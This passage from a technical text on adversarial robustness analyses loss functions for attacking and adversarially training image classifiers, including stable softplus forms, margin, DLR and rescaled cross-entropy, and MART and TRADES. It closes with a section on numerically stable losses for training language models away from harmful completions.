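Computing cross-entropy from L also repairs its absorption problem. The function log(1 + exp(x)) is known as softplus, and a version that cannot overflow is

```
softplus(x):
    return max(x, 0) + log1p(exp(-abs(x)))

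cross_entropy(z, y):
    return softplus(log_odds(z, y))
```

For the same three logits in float32, this returns a loss of 2.075 × 10⁻⁹ and the correct values for all three gradient entries. The gradient is correct because the backward pass multiplies −1 by the small factor instead of subtracting 1 from a rounded probability. A library's own softplus is safer because automatic differentiation of the formula above can return 0 or 1 at x = 0, where the derivative is one half. The gradient still shrinks like exp(−Δ) and becomes zero at the underflow threshold.

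Quétant and colleagues derive the two-class form of this function and switch to a linear formula for extreme inputs, but writing the function with the absolute value makes the switch unnecessary. Softplus also gives the earlier terms for any class j. If L_j is the log-odds loss with j in place of y, then log p_j = −softplus(L_j) and log(1 − p_j) = −softplus(−L_j). Unlike the difference of two LSEs, these expressions remain accurate when the result is close to zero.

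An evaluator who cannot change the loss function can also restore the missing entry by applying log-softmax to the logits before passing them to the library's cross-entropy. The exponentials of log-probabilities sum to 1, so their LSE is zero and the extra log-softmax doesn't change the loss in exact arithmetic. Applying softmax twice does change it. The usual backward pass of log-softmax subtracts p_i times the sum of all incoming gradient entries from the i-th entry. In the example, the incoming entries are 0, 2.061 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.389 × 10⁻¹¹, so the true-class entry becomes −2.075 × 10⁻⁹, the correct value. The computed loss is still zero, so this helps plain PGD more than APGD.

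If a model returns only softmax probabilities, the log-odds loss is still usable up to the underflow threshold. The program must add up the wrong-class probabilities instead of computing 1 − p_y:

L = log( Σ_{i≠y} p_i ) − log p_y

In the example, this gives log(2.075 × 10⁻⁹) − log 1 = −19.993, and backpropagation through the softmax returns the correct entries to within rounding error.

For an ensemble that averages probabilities, the loss becomes

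L = LSE over r of log(1 − p_y^(r)) − LSE over r of log p_y^(r)

where the softplus formulas supply the terms for each member. The two log R terms cancel. When every member is confident in the true class, the gradient is close to a weighted average of the members' own log-odds gradients, with the most weight on the least confident member. It therefore keeps its normal size, and the attack targets the ensemble's actual prediction without changing the model.

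### Identical steps in exact arithmetic

Suppose two PGD attacks start from the same point, one on cross-entropy and the other on the log-odds loss. Their gradients differ only by the factor 1 − p_y, which is positive for any finite logits, so the gradients have the same sign at every pixel. In exact arithmetic, both attacks therefore take the same step at every iteration, and any difference between the runs in practice comes from rounding.

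The argument also applies to APGD because cross-entropy increases whenever L does, so the same steps count as progress under either loss. It holds for ℓ2 attacks that divide the gradient by its length, too.

In their analysis of adversarial training, Ding and colleagues note that PGD uses only the direction of the gradient, so it should find the same perturbation with either loss. They infer this from the fact that the two gradients are proportional, and do not compare two runs. The idea of using this prediction to test for rounding errors also comes from derivation rather than experiment.

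The closest published experiment is the ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues. Their models have only two classes, so their comparison of cross-entropy with the margin loss is exactly this test. The log-odds loss extends the test to models with more classes, which makes it suitable for auditing a reported robustness figure.

The derivation requires each image's step to depend only on the direction of that image's current gradient. Momentum on raw gradients breaks this condition, and so does Adam. For example, if p_y is 0.999 at one step and 0.5 at the next, the factors 1 − p_y are 0.001 and 0.5. With momentum, the cross-entropy attack then gives the later gradient 500 times the relative weight that the log-odds attack gives it, apart from any decay. Momentum is harmless if the attack first divides every gradient by its length.

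Combining gradients from different images also breaks the equivalence. An attack that looks for one perturbation to fool many images adds up their gradients, and cross-entropy scales each by a different factor. The same problem arises for models with random components when Croce and Hein's method averages 20 gradients per step. Averaging the loss over a batch is fine as long as the model processes each image separately, which it doesn't with batch normalization in training mode.

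Both runs also need the same random start, step sizes and stopping rule, and the loss must have no other terms. A penalty on the size of the perturbation would have a different relative weight in each run. Label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the target, breaks the proportionality because the loss no longer depends only on p_y.

Even when both gradients work correctly, the two runs will not agree perfectly. Some pixels have a gradient so close to zero that rounding error determines its sign, and the runs may diverge after many steps. Two cross-entropy runs on a graphics processor can differ for the same reason, so repeating the cross-entropy run shows how much variation to expect. If accuracy is higher under cross-entropy by much more than that variation, this is strong evidence that the cross-entropy gradient has failed.

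The measured accuracy can be wrong even when the runs agree. Rounding inside the network's layers can make both gradients inaccurate, and a layer that blocks gradients stops both attacks. The log-odds loss also orders points the same way as cross-entropy, so with three or more classes both losses can be higher for a correctly classified point than for a misclassified one.

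## Choosing the loss for the attack

Fixing the numerical errors in a loss does not change the direction its gradient has in exact arithmetic. With three or more classes, that direction differs between cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss, and the choice between them can change measured robust accuracy by several percentage points. An evaluator therefore needs a loss whose gradient does not vanish in float32 and leads towards a misclassification.

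### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested seven objectives on the same task. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model predict a chosen class t, by minimizing

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The objective f should be zero or negative exactly when the model predicts t, and the constant c sets how much f counts relative to the size of the change. For each image, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimizer in each round. The table gives their results on 1,000 MNIST cases with randomly chosen target classes, using the same method of keeping pixels between 0 and 1 as their final attack.

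| Objective | Built from | Success rate | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy plus a constant | log-probabilities | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2: max(0, largest other p − p_t) | probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3: softplus(largest other p − p_t) − log 2 | probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4: max(0, 0.5 − p_t) | probabilities | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5: a logarithm of p_t | log-probabilities | 100% | 3.58 |
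| f6: max(0, largest other z − z_t) | logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| f7: softplus(largest other z − z_t) − log 2 | logits | 100% | 3.53 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the low average for f2 comes from the easier 44% of cases. Among the objectives that always succeeded, f6 needed the smallest changes. Cross-entropy never failed, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven. The three objectives built from probabilities often failed, and against the hardest target class for each image they succeeded in at most 24% of cases.

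They explain the difference by the choice of the constant c. If an objective depends on the probability p_t, its gradient is tiny at the original image, where p_t is close to zero, and much larger near the decision boundary. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, when the objective far outweighs the penalty on the size of the change. The target logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from the image to the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. An objective built from logits therefore has a fairly steady gradient, so one value of c works throughout the search.

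This explains the failure of f4 well, but it does not fit targeted cross-entropy, because the gradient of −log p_t is close to full strength when p_t is tiny, as the logits (110, 0) showed earlier. The printed formulas also contain mistakes. The sign of f1 would push the image away from the target, and f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive. The obvious correction to f5 is −log(2p_t), which is targeted cross-entropy minus a constant. If the experiment used that formula, cross-entropy came within about 3% of the best objective on these networks, and f1 must have been a different loss. The experiment is strong evidence against attacking probabilities directly, but much weaker evidence against using cross-entropy on models of ordinary confidence.

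Losses computed on logits have a clearer advantage on very confident models. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 and drops the division at test time. Carlini and Wagner found that this raised the average sum of absolute logits from 5.8 to 482. The cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero in float32, and earlier attacks failed. With the logit-based loss f6, their attack succeeded on every image.

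Dividing the logits by the temperature again also restored the gradient, and an attack using the L-BFGS optimizer then worked with cross-entropy. The single-step attack FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Underflow is an unlikely reason, because the division had returned the logits to roughly their normal size.

### The margin loss and the DLR loss

For an untargeted attack within a fixed budget, f6 becomes the margin loss:

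max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number multiplies the gradient by the same number and leaves every sign unchanged, so an ℓ∞ attack takes the same steps at any ordinary scale. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. In float32, the logits would have to shrink by a factor of about 10³⁸ before gradient entries of ordinary size underflowed. Much less extreme rescaling matters if the attack adds a second term to the loss, such as a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

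Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to have no scale at all. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z_π1, z_π2, z_π3 and so on, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels within each difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive factor doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. When the model classifies the input correctly, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it reaches 0 at the decision boundary.

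The denominator also changes the direction of the gradient. Let D be the denominator and r the ratio (z_π1 − z_π2)/D, so that the loss on a correctly classified input is −r. Differentiating with respect to the three largest logits gives

(1/D) · ( −(1 − r), 1, −r )

and zero for every other logit. Near the decision boundary r is close to 0, and the gradient has almost the same direction as that of the margin loss. If the second and third logits are nearly equal, r is close to 1 and the entry for the true class almost vanishes. For the logits (8, 5, 4.99), the gradient is about (−0.001, 0.332, −0.331). The attack then mostly separates the two wrong classes from each other and does little to lower the true one. This is a property of the formula, and float64 would not change it.

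When the top three logits are nearly tied, the direction is unstable. With (5.0002, 5.0001, 5.0000), r is 0.5, but changing the middle logit by 0.0001 moves r to 0 or 1. The factor 1/D also becomes very large, which can disrupt an attack that accumulates raw gradients with momentum. In bfloat16 all three logits round to 5, so the loss is 0/0. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents the NaN but cannot recover the differences lost to rounding.

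The DLR loss needs at least three classes. Dividing by z_π1 − z_π2 in a two-class model would make the loss −1 at every correctly classified point, with a gradient of zero. The targeted version needs four:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

Croce and Hein changed the denominator because the original one would make the loss constant whenever the target was the third most likely class. With the new denominator, however, when the target is unlikely, the attack can raise the loss it maximizes by making the true class stronger. For example, with logits (8, 5, 4, 3, 0), where the first class is correct and the last is the target, the loss is −8/4.5, or −1.78. Raising the true logit from 8 to 9 increases the loss to −9/5.5, or −1.64. The plain difference z_t − z_y doesn't have this problem because it falls when the true logit rises.

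Despite these quirks, DLR performed well. Croce and Hein ran APGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, robust accuracy with the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points higher than with DLR and never more than 5 points lower. For ℓ2 attacks, the three losses gave very similar results.

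Attacking several target classes in turn gave better results than one untargeted loss, except on MNIST, where untargeted DLR was usually stronger. On the CIFAR and ImageNet models, targeted DLR with nine classes beat untargeted DLR with five random restarts in 35 of 36 cases. Targeted DLR was within 12 points of the best attack in AutoAttack on every model, while APGD on cross-entropy fell as much as 89 points behind.

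Cross-entropy lowered accuracy more than DLR did on all nine models with random components that Croce and Hein tested. An input just across the decision boundary of such a model may be classified correctly on the next run. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the first misclassification, so the resulting adversarial examples are more likely to stay misclassified on later runs.

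### Cross-entropy on rescaled logits

Another approach keeps cross-entropy but changes its input logits. Dividing the logits by a fixed number, as with the distilled networks, requires the evaluator to know a suitable number, and no single number suits both the images that the network classifies with high confidence and those it classifies with low confidence.

Researchers tried several adaptive remedies. In 2020, Lee and Chandrakasan introduced a compensation that did not change the logits but aimed the loss at the second most likely class. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Schwinn and colleagues proposed the Jitter loss, which divides the logits by their largest absolute value before the softmax and adds random noise to the output. The division removes the logits' scale but is sensitive to shifts. For example, adding 1,000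 to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged but makes the rescaled logits almost equal.

Yu and Xu divide by the logit gap instead, which no shift can affect. Their loss, MIFPE ("minimizing the impact of floating-point errors"), is cross-entropy computed on

z · T/Δ

with T set to 1. The largest two rescaled logits are then always exactly 1 apart. In two-class models, the more likely class gets a probability of 73% however confident the original model was, so the true-class entry of the gradient is safe from absorption and the runner-up's entry is safe from underflow.

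```
rescaled_ce(z, y, T = 1):
    gap = largest logit - second largest, held constant in the backward pass
    w = T * (z - max(z)) / gap
    return cross_entropy(w, y)
```

The backward pass must treat the gap as a constant. In a two-class model, the rescaled gap equals T at every correctly classified point, so the loss is the same at all of them, and differentiating through the gap as well would give a zero gradient. Subtracting the largest logit before the division keeps the rescaled logits small and accurate. The code also has to handle exact ties, where the gap is zero.

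With more than two classes, rescaling changes the direction of the attack. The table shows how each loss divides its upward push between the logits of two wrong classes. The first logit belongs to the true class.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Rescaled cross-entropy, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 0) | 73% and 27% | 100% and 0% | 53% and 47% |
| (3, 2.99, 1.99) | 73% and 27% | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |

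Cross-entropy weights the two wrong classes in the same ratio at both points, because the ratio depends only on the difference between their logits. The same is true of the log-odds loss. The rescaled loss weights both wrong classes almost equally while the model is confident, then concentrates the weight on the nearer one as the input approaches the decision boundary.

Rescaling can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose that brightening a pixel changes the logits (9, 1, 0) at rates of 0.5, 1.5 and −1. Up to a positive factor, the cross-entropy gradient for that pixel is −0.5 + 1.10 − 0.27 = +0.33, and the rescaled gradient is −0.5 + 0.80 − 0.47 = −0.17. The attack using the original gradient therefore brightens the pixel, while the attack using the rescaled gradient darkens it, even when there is no rounding error.

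The following table compares the four losses on an input that the model still classifies correctly.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient with respect to the logits | Effect of multiplying the logits by a > 0 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | LSE(z) − z_y | p_y − 1 for the true class, p_i for the others | Changes size and direction; large a causes absorption and underflow | Depends on the model's confidence |
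| Margin | max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y | −1 for the true class, +1 for the best wrong class | Multiplies the gradient by a; same signs | Ignores all other wrong classes |
| DLR | Margin divided by z_π1 − z_π3 | (1/D) · (−(1 − r), 1, −r) for the top three | Loss unchanged; gradient divided by a; same signs | Needs three classes; poor direction when wrong classes tie |
| Rescaled cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on zT/Δ | T/Δ times the cross-entropy gradient at zT/Δ | Loss unchanged; gradient divided by a; same signs | Divides by zero at a tie; direction depends on T |

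Yu and Xu compared the four losses using PGD with 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size. Accuracy was lowest with MIFPE on every model they list. For all 19 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm, it was within 0.6 percentage points of the lowest accuracy on RobustBench for each model, which came from attacks with at least 4,900 steps. On MNIST it was up to 3.8 points above the lowest accuracy known, so a single run with this loss can still miss many adversarial examples.

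### Does rounding explain the improvement?

MIFPE prevents underflow. Yu and Xu also attribute much of its advantage on models with small logit gaps to rounding errors, which they believe distort cross-entropy even when the gaps are far too small to cause underflow.

They first did a two-class calculation in float16, fixing an image and its logits, varying T, and measuring the relative error of the gradient. The error was 100% when T was above the underflow threshold, lowest near T = 1, and larger again as T approached zero. When they attacked the TRADES model in float16 with the gap fixed at T, robust accuracy and the share of unchanged pixels followed similar curves.

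The three curves have the same shape, which suggests that underflow plays a role, and some pixel gradients probably did underflow in float16. But an intermediate T could work best even in exact arithmetic, because T also changes the objective in the ten-class attack, whereas it cannot change the gradient's direction in the two-class calculation.

The precision experiment described earlier gave nearly the same results in float16, float32 and float64, which suggests that the change of objective was responsible rather than rounding errors. Yu and Xu conclude instead that higher precision is not a practical cure for rounding errors, which is a less natural reading of the results.

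The margin loss avoids softmax and its rounding errors, so it should match MIFPE if MIFPE's advantage comes from more accurate arithmetic. The two gave almost identical results (40.06% for MIFPE and 40.07% for the margin loss) on the neural level sets model, where underflow does stop the cross-entropy attack. But on the other 18 CIFAR-10 models, MIFPE was better by 0.4 to 2.2 points, which also suggests that its advantage there has another source.

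Yu and Xu also tracked the difference between the true logit and the highest wrong logit for images that resisted attacks using cross-entropy but not those using MIFPE. With cross-entropy, the difference fell quickly to just above zero and stayed there, while with MIFPE it fell smoothly below zero. They suspect that rounding errors grow as an image approaches the decision boundary, because the relative error in their float16 curve rises when T is small.

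However, a small T in that experiment multiplies the logits by a small factor, which also shrinks the gradient. Plain cross-entropy applies no such factor. For the logits (3, 2.99, 1.99), every probability is between 0.1 and 0.5, and float32 represents them all to about seven digits. The way each loss divides its push among the wrong classes explains the stalled attack better. Cross-entropy puts 27% of the push on the third class, which is far behind, while MIFPE puts all of it on the second, which needs only another 0.01 to catch up with the first.

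Yu and Xu's last argument is that losses such as the margin loss and DLR weaken the attack by discarding logits. They multiplied the logits by a factor chosen so that all but the n largest underflowed, and attacked the TRADES model in float32 with n between 3 and 10. The attack became stronger as n grew, although the differences were only about one percentage point.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment changes more than the number of logits. A smaller n requires a larger factor, which also moves weight towards the runner-up among the remaining logits. Many rescaled gaps would also exceed 16.64, so standard float32 cross-entropy would lose the true-class entry of the gradient. Repeating the experiment in float64 with the same factors would remove that absorption in many cases and show how much of the effect remains. The number of logits also doesn't generally determine which loss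 works better, since the margin loss uses only two and still beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 19 CIFAR-10 models.

The most direct test of the rounding hypothesis would be an attack that uses the log-odds loss, whose gradient has exactly the same direction as that of cross-entropy. If rounding in the softmax were the problem, this attack should match MIFPE on the TRADES model. If it performed like plain cross-entropy, MIFPE's improvement would have to come from its different gradient direction.

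### The best value of T

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 paper by Yu, Xu and three colleagues, replaces the fixed T = 1 with a value t\* that the attack recomputes at every step. They call the result T-MIFPE. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, t\* maximizes

g(t) = (t/Δ) · (1 − p_top)

where p_top is the probability of the largest logit after rescaling with T = t. The reasoning is that the largest possible gradient should have the smallest relative error.

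The two-class case has a simple solution. There 1 − p_top is 1/(1 + exp(t)), and setting the derivative of t/(1 + exp(t)) to zero gives

t = 1 + exp(−t)

which has the solution t ≈ 1.278. At that point t/(1 + exp(t)) is 0.2785, compared with 0.2689 at T = 1. By the paper's own measure, the original choice was therefore only about 3.4% below the optimum. In a two-class ℓ∞ attack the difference has no effect at all, because every positive T gives the same signs as long as nothing underflows.

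More classes can move the optimum further. If the K − 1 wrong logits are all equal, the condition becomes t = 1 + (K − 1)exp(−t), whose solution is about 2.10 for ten classes.

The general proof contains an error. It writes the numerator of g′(t) as

h(t) = B² − B + tS/Δ

where B is the sum of the exponentials exp(t(z_j − z_π1)/Δ) and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_π1. The paper calls h linear and decreasing, but B and S both depend on t. With two classes,

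h(t) = exp(−t) · (1 + exp(−t) − t)

This function starts at 2, crosses zero at 1.278, reaches its lowest value of about −0.12 near t = 2.2, and then rises back towards zero.

The published formula, t\* = ΔB(B − 1)/(−S), has to be solved for t\*, because B and S also depend on t\*. For two classes, evaluating B and S at t = 1 gives t\* = 1.368. Substituting each new value back into B and S gives 1.255, then 1.285, and eventually 1.278.

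The equation can also have more than one solution. Take a 1,000-class model whose runner-up is 1 below the top logit and whose other 998 classes are all 100 below it. Then g is 0.0442 at t = 0.05, 0.0464 at 0.06 and 0.0446 at 0.08, before it rises to about 0.28 near t = 1.28. A solver that starts near zero could stop at the first, lower peak. Such logits are unusual, and the mistake doesn't affect the two-class result.

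A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes a fixed rounding error. It takes the gradient's maximum error to be a constant set by the number format, 2⁻²³ for float32, and divides it by the size of the gradient. But floating-point rounding error scales with the size of the number, so a small gradient can be as accurate in relative terms as a large one until it approaches underflow.

Computing p_y − 1 introduces a fixed error because p_y is close to 1. Backpropagation then multiplies the result by t/Δ, which scales the error and the gradient together, so the relative error depends only on 1 − p_y. This relative error keeps shrinking as t approaches zero and has no minimum near 1.278, so the theory does not justify the recommended scale.

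Once an untargeted attack has succeeded, or while a targeted one has not, T-MIFPE instead chooses the largest t that keeps the probability of the true or target class from underflowing, with a minimum of 1. The underflow threshold is about seven times higher in float64 than in float32, so changing the format alone can make the same attack use a scale seven times larger and follow a different direction. The experiments cover only untargeted attacks.

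An evaluator loses very little by keeping T = 1. T-MIFPE's measured gains over MIFPE are at most about 0.2 percentage points, and many are 0.01 to 0.03, which is one to three images in a test set of 10,000. T-MIFPE was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet models. Each result comes from one random seed. The figures for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR match those that Yu and Xu published in 2023 with a different step-size schedule, so only the comparison with MIFPE is like for like.

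### Switching losses during the attack

Changing losses partway through an attack could achieve the same effect without rescaling, if a broad objective helps at the start and a narrow one helps near the boundary. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried this with cross-entropy and DLR in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026). Their basic variant uses cross-entropy only in APGD's initialization, which computes the gradient at the starting point. It uses untargeted DLR afterward. They tested it on adversarially trained wide residual networks, and the table shows the results for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255.

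| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 272 |
| DLR start, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy start, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy start, extra steps, then DLR | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The extra steps push each image away from its tenth most likely class, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely one. They continue until the tenth-ranked class stops changing across the batch. This version came within 0.15 points of targeted DLR in one seventh of the time. Starting with cross-entropy beat DLR on all twelve models in the study. The extra steps improved the results slightly more, leaving a gap to targeted DLR of at most 0.7 points.

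The loss used for a single gradient has a surprisingly large effect. APGD's first step has size 2ε, the largest in the attack, so it mostly determines where the search begins. The DLR gradient may give a poor direction for that step because it nearly ignores the true class whenever two wrong classes are almost tied, while cross-entropy lowers the true class's score relative to all the others. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not test this explanation.

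APGD returns to the point with the highest recorded loss, which could also contribute. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR cannot exceed zero on a correctly classified input. If the program kept the cross-entropy value from initialization as its record, no later point could exceed it until the attack succeeded, and every restart would return to the starting point. The paper does not describe how it handles the switch from cross-entropy to DLR. Anyone who implements the method should recompute the starting loss with DLR before entering the main loop.

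Cross-entropy is also a risky loss to start with when the model is very confident, because if the first gradient underflows, the first step leaves the input unchanged. The log-odds loss would start the attack in exactly the same direction without that risk.

The hybrid is most useful when an evaluator lacks the compute for targeted attacks. Adding it to targeted DLR lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 67.29% to 67.25%. For an important result, it is safer to attack with several losses and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, because the losses fail on different images.

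The table below lists the recommended loss for common situations. Where that loss is cross-entropy, the program should compute it from the logits in the stable form.

| Situation | Suitable loss | Reason or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Margin loss | Same direction as cross-entropy in exact arithmetic; DLR is undefined |
| Logit gaps above the absorption threshold | Margin loss, DLR or rescaled cross-entropy | The gradient does not vanish as confidence grows |
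| Three or more classes, time for one untargeted run | Rescaled cross-entropy with T = 1, or a cross-entropy start followed by DLR | Both come close to much slower attacks on CIFAR-10 |
| Final figure for a published defence | Targeted DLR on several classes, combined with other losses and a gradient-free attack | Targeted DLR needs at least four classes |
| Model with random components | Cross-entropy with gradients averaged over several runs | Continues to lower the true class's probability after a misclassification |
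| Search for the smallest successful change | Margin loss | Its steady gradient suits a fixed weight c |
| Top three logits often nearly equal, or logits in 16-bit arithmetic | Margin loss | DLR and rescaled cross-entropy divide by small differences |
| Test of whether rounding caused an attack to fail | Log-odds loss against cross-entropy | The exact directions are identical, so any large difference comes from the arithmetic |

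## Stable losses in adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by attacking it while it learns. For each batch of training images, the program runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, write the objective as

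min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, δ for a perturbation within the budget and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the weight update. Their experiments cover plain adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART. In all three, ten PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 come before each weight update.

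### Failures in the attack and in the weight update

If the gradient underflows during the inner attack, the image stays at its starting point, and the model trains on an easy example instead of a hard one. The program reports no error, and the training loss is lower than it should be.

A logarithm of zero in the outer loss is much easier to notice. The program adds up the gradients of all the images in a batch, so one NaN spreads to nearly every weight. An outer gradient that underflows has a milder effect, because the affected image just stops contributing to the update. If an image has a large enough logit gap, the gradients for both the attack and the weight update can underflow, so the attack cannot change the image and the image does not affect the weights.

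An experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, suggests how much harm the unperturbed images do. They adversarially trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They then retrained it with one group of images left unperturbed. Robustness dropped sharply when this group was the misclassified 13%, but only slightly when it was an equally large group of correctly classified images.

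Underflow affects images that the model classifies correctly and very confidently, so a modest number of these failures should do little damage. However, Wang and colleagues kept their group of correctly classified images at 13%, whereas the group affected by underflow can grow as the model becomes more confident. They also found that using a weaker attack, FGSM, on their correctly classified group tended to reduce robustness.

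### MART and its constants

MART, the method that Wang and colleagues built on this experiment, gives misclassified images more weight. With x as the clean image and x̂ as the perturbed one, its loss is

−log p_y(x̂) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x̂)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂)) · (1 − p_y(x))

The first term is cross-entropy. The second, which the paper calls a margin term, penalizes the most likely wrong class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k), which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p and is zero only when they are equal. The KL term pulls the two predictions together, most strongly when the model is unsure of the clean image or gets it wrong.

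A literal float32 implementation of the margin term takes the logarithm of zero when the largest wrong logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of all the others by more than 16.64. The code repository *Friendly Adversarial Training* contains a MART loss based on the official code, and it prevents this with three small constants:

```
log(1.0001 - p + 1e-12)     margin term
log(p_adv + 1e-12)          inside the divergence
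1.0000001 - p_y             weight on the divergence
```

The code applies the first logarithm to every class and then selects the entry for the most likely wrong class. Without the offset, a confident correct answer would therefore cause a numerical failure, just as a confident mistake would. The true class's probability would round to 1, its unused entry would become log(0), and the backward pass would divide zero by zero.

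The 1e-12 in the margin term has no effect in float32. The smallest number it is added to is about 10⁻⁴, where neighbouring float32 values are 7 × 10⁻¹² apart, so the sum rounds back to the original number. Only the extra 0.0001 prevents a logarithm of zero, and it also limits the term to −log(0.0001) = 9.21.

The offset weakens the gradient before the term reaches that limit. In exact arithmetic, the derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to the wrong class's logit is p. The offset c multiplies this derivative by (1 − p)/(1 − p + c). The table shows the effect for different leads, where the lead is the wrong class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the other logits.

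| Lead of the wrong class | Exact term | Term with offset | Exact gradient | Gradient with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 5.007 | 4.992 | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| 9.21 | 9.210 | 8.517 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 12.000 | 9.151 | 1.000 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 20.000 | 9.210 | 1.000 | 0.00002 |

The exact form needs no constants. Using the softplus and log-odds functions defined earlier, the first two terms of the loss become

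```
boosted_cross_entropy(z, y):
    j = index of the largest logit other than z[y]
    return softplus(log_odds(z, y)) + softplus(-log_odds(z, j))
```

This version grows linearly with the lead, and the margin term's gradient with respect to any logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a loss does not have to be bounded to be stable.

MART still learns with the offset. Suppose the model confidently picks a wrong class and the true class has nearly all the remaining probability. Cross-entropy then pushes the two logits together with a gradient of magnitude about 1 on each, and the margin term without the offset adds about the same again. With the offset, the margin term's gradient disappears, but the cross-entropy gradient remains.

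Such confident mistakes are probably rare late in adversarial training, since Yu and Xu found gaps of at most 10 in the TRADES model. They are more likely when training starts from an ordinary pretrained network, where PGD can cause very confident errors.

The other two constants matter less. The constant 10⁻¹² inside the divergence halves the gradient for a class whose probability has fallen to 10⁻¹². The TRADES loss in the same repository avoids this by computing the log-softmax directly from the logits. The constant 1.0000001 keeps the weight on the divergence above zero, but the minimum is only about 10⁻⁷. All three constants appear only in the training loss, so they cannot interfere with an attack on the finished model.

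### Training language models away from harmful text

Some adversarial training methods for language models use the same kind of logarithm. R2D2, released with the HarmBench safety benchmark, and latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations, include a loss of the form −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to a harmful completion. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) by classification over a vocabulary of many thousands.

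The literal formula breaks when p is close to 1, where the model most needs correcting. In bfloat16, 1 − p becomes zero once p exceeds about 99.6%. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, reach that level for reasons unrelated to harm. One such token can make the whole batch's gradient NaN.

For a token t, the exact loss is

−log(1 − p_t) = softplus(z_t − LSE over k≠t)

The derivative of −log(1 − p_t) with respect to the logit z_t is p_t, so the gradient is largest when the model is certain of the harmful token and shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. Minimizing log p_t instead would give a derivative of 1 − p_t, which is largest when the token is already improbable. Because log p_t also has no lower bound, training could keep distorting the model long after it had stopped producing the harmful text.

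A program can also ignore tokens whose log-probability is below a cut-off such as −5. The derivative there is only 0.0067, so the cut-off removes very little gradient from any one token, but it prevents thousands of small gradients from adding up over long completions. The log-sum-exp form is still needed, because the cut-off only removes tokens with p near 0 and the numerical failure occurs when p is near 1.

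The gradient also depends on whether p is the probability of one token or of the whole completion. Suppose a harmful completion has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9. The whole completion has probability 0.12, and the derivative of −log(1 − 0.12) with respect to each token's logit is about 0.014. With the per-token loss, the derivative is 0.9, about 65 times as large.

If a harmful completion has 200 tokens, and the model assigns each one a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole completion has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The whole-completion loss then has almost no gradient, even in exact arithmetic, although the model is still likely to produce each next harmful token. The per-token loss still has a useful gradient in this case, but it also penalizes harmless tokens within the harmful text.

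### The starting point of TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES after splitting a model's error under attack into two parts, its ordinary classification error and a boundary error. TRADES minimizes

−log p_y(x) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂))

and its inner attack looks for the x̂ that maximizes the divergence. The true label plays no part in this search.

Let p be the clean prediction and q the prediction on the perturbed image. The gradient of such a loss with respect to the perturbed image's logits is q − p, which is zero at the clean image. The divergence is never negative, so its value of zero there is a minimum, and an attack that starts at the clean image has no gradient to follow in any number format.

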